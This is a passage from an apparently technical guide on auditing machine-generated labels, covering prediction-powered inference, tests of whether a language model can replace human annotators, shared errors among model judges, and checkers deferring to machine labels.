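where n is the number of checked labels and N is the number of silver ones. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.0367/1,000 + 0.1056/100,000), or 1.2 points. The gold labels alone would give 10.0% with a margin of 1.9 points, and reaching 1.2 points without the silver labels would take about 2,400 checks.

The method can be less precise than using gold labels alone when the machine is inaccurate or the category is rare. If only 1% of conversations were harmful and the machine made errors at the same rates as before, its false alarms would far outnumber the real cases, and the corrected estimate would have a margin about 1.7 times as wide as the one from gold labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the silver labels by a weight λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ to 0 ignores the silver labels, and setting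 it to 1 gives the original method.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that, with the best λ and a large silver set, the required number of gold labels falls by a fraction about equal to the squared correlation between gold and silver labels. In the example with 10% harmful conversations, the squared correlation is 0.66, so about 340 checks would be as informative as 1,000 without the silver labels. With 1% harmful conversations, it is 0.20, so the number of checks needed falls by only a fifth.

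Prediction-powered inference leaves every wrong label in place, so it does not help a model that will train on those labels. It also requires a random gold sample, since labels that people checked because they looked suspicious would give the wrong correction.

### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

A developer may also want to know whether a model can take over from the annotators for the rest of a project. Its agreement with the majority label doesn't settle this, because individual annotators also disagree with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each annotator instead. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the test proceeds as follows:

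1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and this annotator agree with the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Test whether the model's success rate is significantly higher than the annotator's minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

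The allowance reflects the higher cost of human labelling. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model agrees better with the other annotators on 12, the annotator it is compared with agrees better on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count as successes for both, so the model's success rate is 82% and the annotator's is 88%. The model passes against this annotator with an allowance of 0.2, but the evidence is too weak for it to pass with 0.1. A model that passes against experts may therefore still be somewhat worse than an expert.

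On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. Success depended heavily on the question. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models passed for colour features but had trouble with shape.

The test needs the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the model included must stay above 0.56, with enough data to rule out luck. About 100 items are often sufficient.

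With standard prompts, the 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 95. Every model passed on judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging persuasiveness. One image dataset had independent correct labels, which allowed a check of the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

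Preference data is harder to test this way. Human agreement was below 0.2 on most of the datasets that compared machine-generated outputs, and a simulated model that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. A developer whose preference data falls below that should improve the annotation guidelines before testing whether a model can replace human annotators. Passing also doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because people and models may share a bias.

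### Agreement among models

Models often make the same mistakes, so a vote among them can miss the errors they share. If their errors were independent, a few votes would catch nearly all mistakes, and voting could replace human checks at little cost.

Suppose two models are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the labels, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

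p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the two models had error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of yes-or-no labels, or 500 in 100,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong on about 2,500. In the worst case, the less accurate model would make all of the other's mistakes, and 5,000 wrong labels would go unnoticed.

Using models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models by training simple classifiers on their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than their variety, but better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors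 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. No number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously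 wrong.

The unanimous judges in SynthAVE did much better, with no errors in 100 checks, although the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Whether a product description mentions a colour is a much clearer question than those in Kohli's experiment, many of which human annotators also disagreed on. Unanimity may be a good reason to check fewer labels on a task like SynthAVE's, but only an audit can show whether a new task is similar.

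Agreement between models is a particularly weak guide to which preference labels to check. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data and derived machine labels from the probabilities each model assigned to the two answers. Agreement between people, measured by weighted kappa, was about 0.4. Agreement between models was at least 0.75 and mostly above 0.8, yet the models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The models disagreed on almost entirely different pairs than the people did, so sending annotators only the pairs on which models disagreed would have missed most of the pairs on which people disagreed.

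Most of the model pairs in that study were two versions of the same model, so their high agreement is unsurprising. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and agreement with people increased with size, so current models would probably agree with people more often.

Contradictory answers can reveal some of the errors that models share, without any human labels. Gorbett and colleagues have each model judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one, because one of the claims must be false. The share of such cases is a guaranteed minimum for how often both models accept a false claim. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low minimum is no evidence that the labels are good.

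### When the checker sees the machine's label

Audits also go wrong when checkers defer to the machine's labels. If they overlook one error in five, a corpus with 5% wrong labels appears to have 4%. That corpus would then pass the 306-check plan about 32% of the time instead of at most 10%.

SynthAVE's audit gives only weak evidence of how large this effect is. One reviewer saw the majority vote before judging it, and another relabelled the same 400 items without seeing it. Deference would lead the first reviewer to overturn fewer labels, but that reviewer overturned 12 and the second overturned five. Because two different people did the work, the gap may reflect differences between them. The counts are also hard to reconcile with Scarinci and colleagues' report that the reviewers gave the same label to 395 of the 400 items, since the counts could then differ by at most five, and they differ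 by seven.

A developer can measure checkers' deference to the machine's labels by planting known errors in the audit. If checkers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they miss about a fifth, so an observed error rate of 4% suggests a true rate of about 5%. With 50 planted errors, the 80% detection rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the machine's real mistakes, since obvious ones would make the checkers look more careful than they are.

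Hiding the machine's label keeps it from biasing the checker but makes each check slower. For an audit of a few hundred labels, an unbiased estimate is worth the extra time. When people are repairing thousands of suspicious labels, showing them the machine's label may save enough work to make up for some missed errors.
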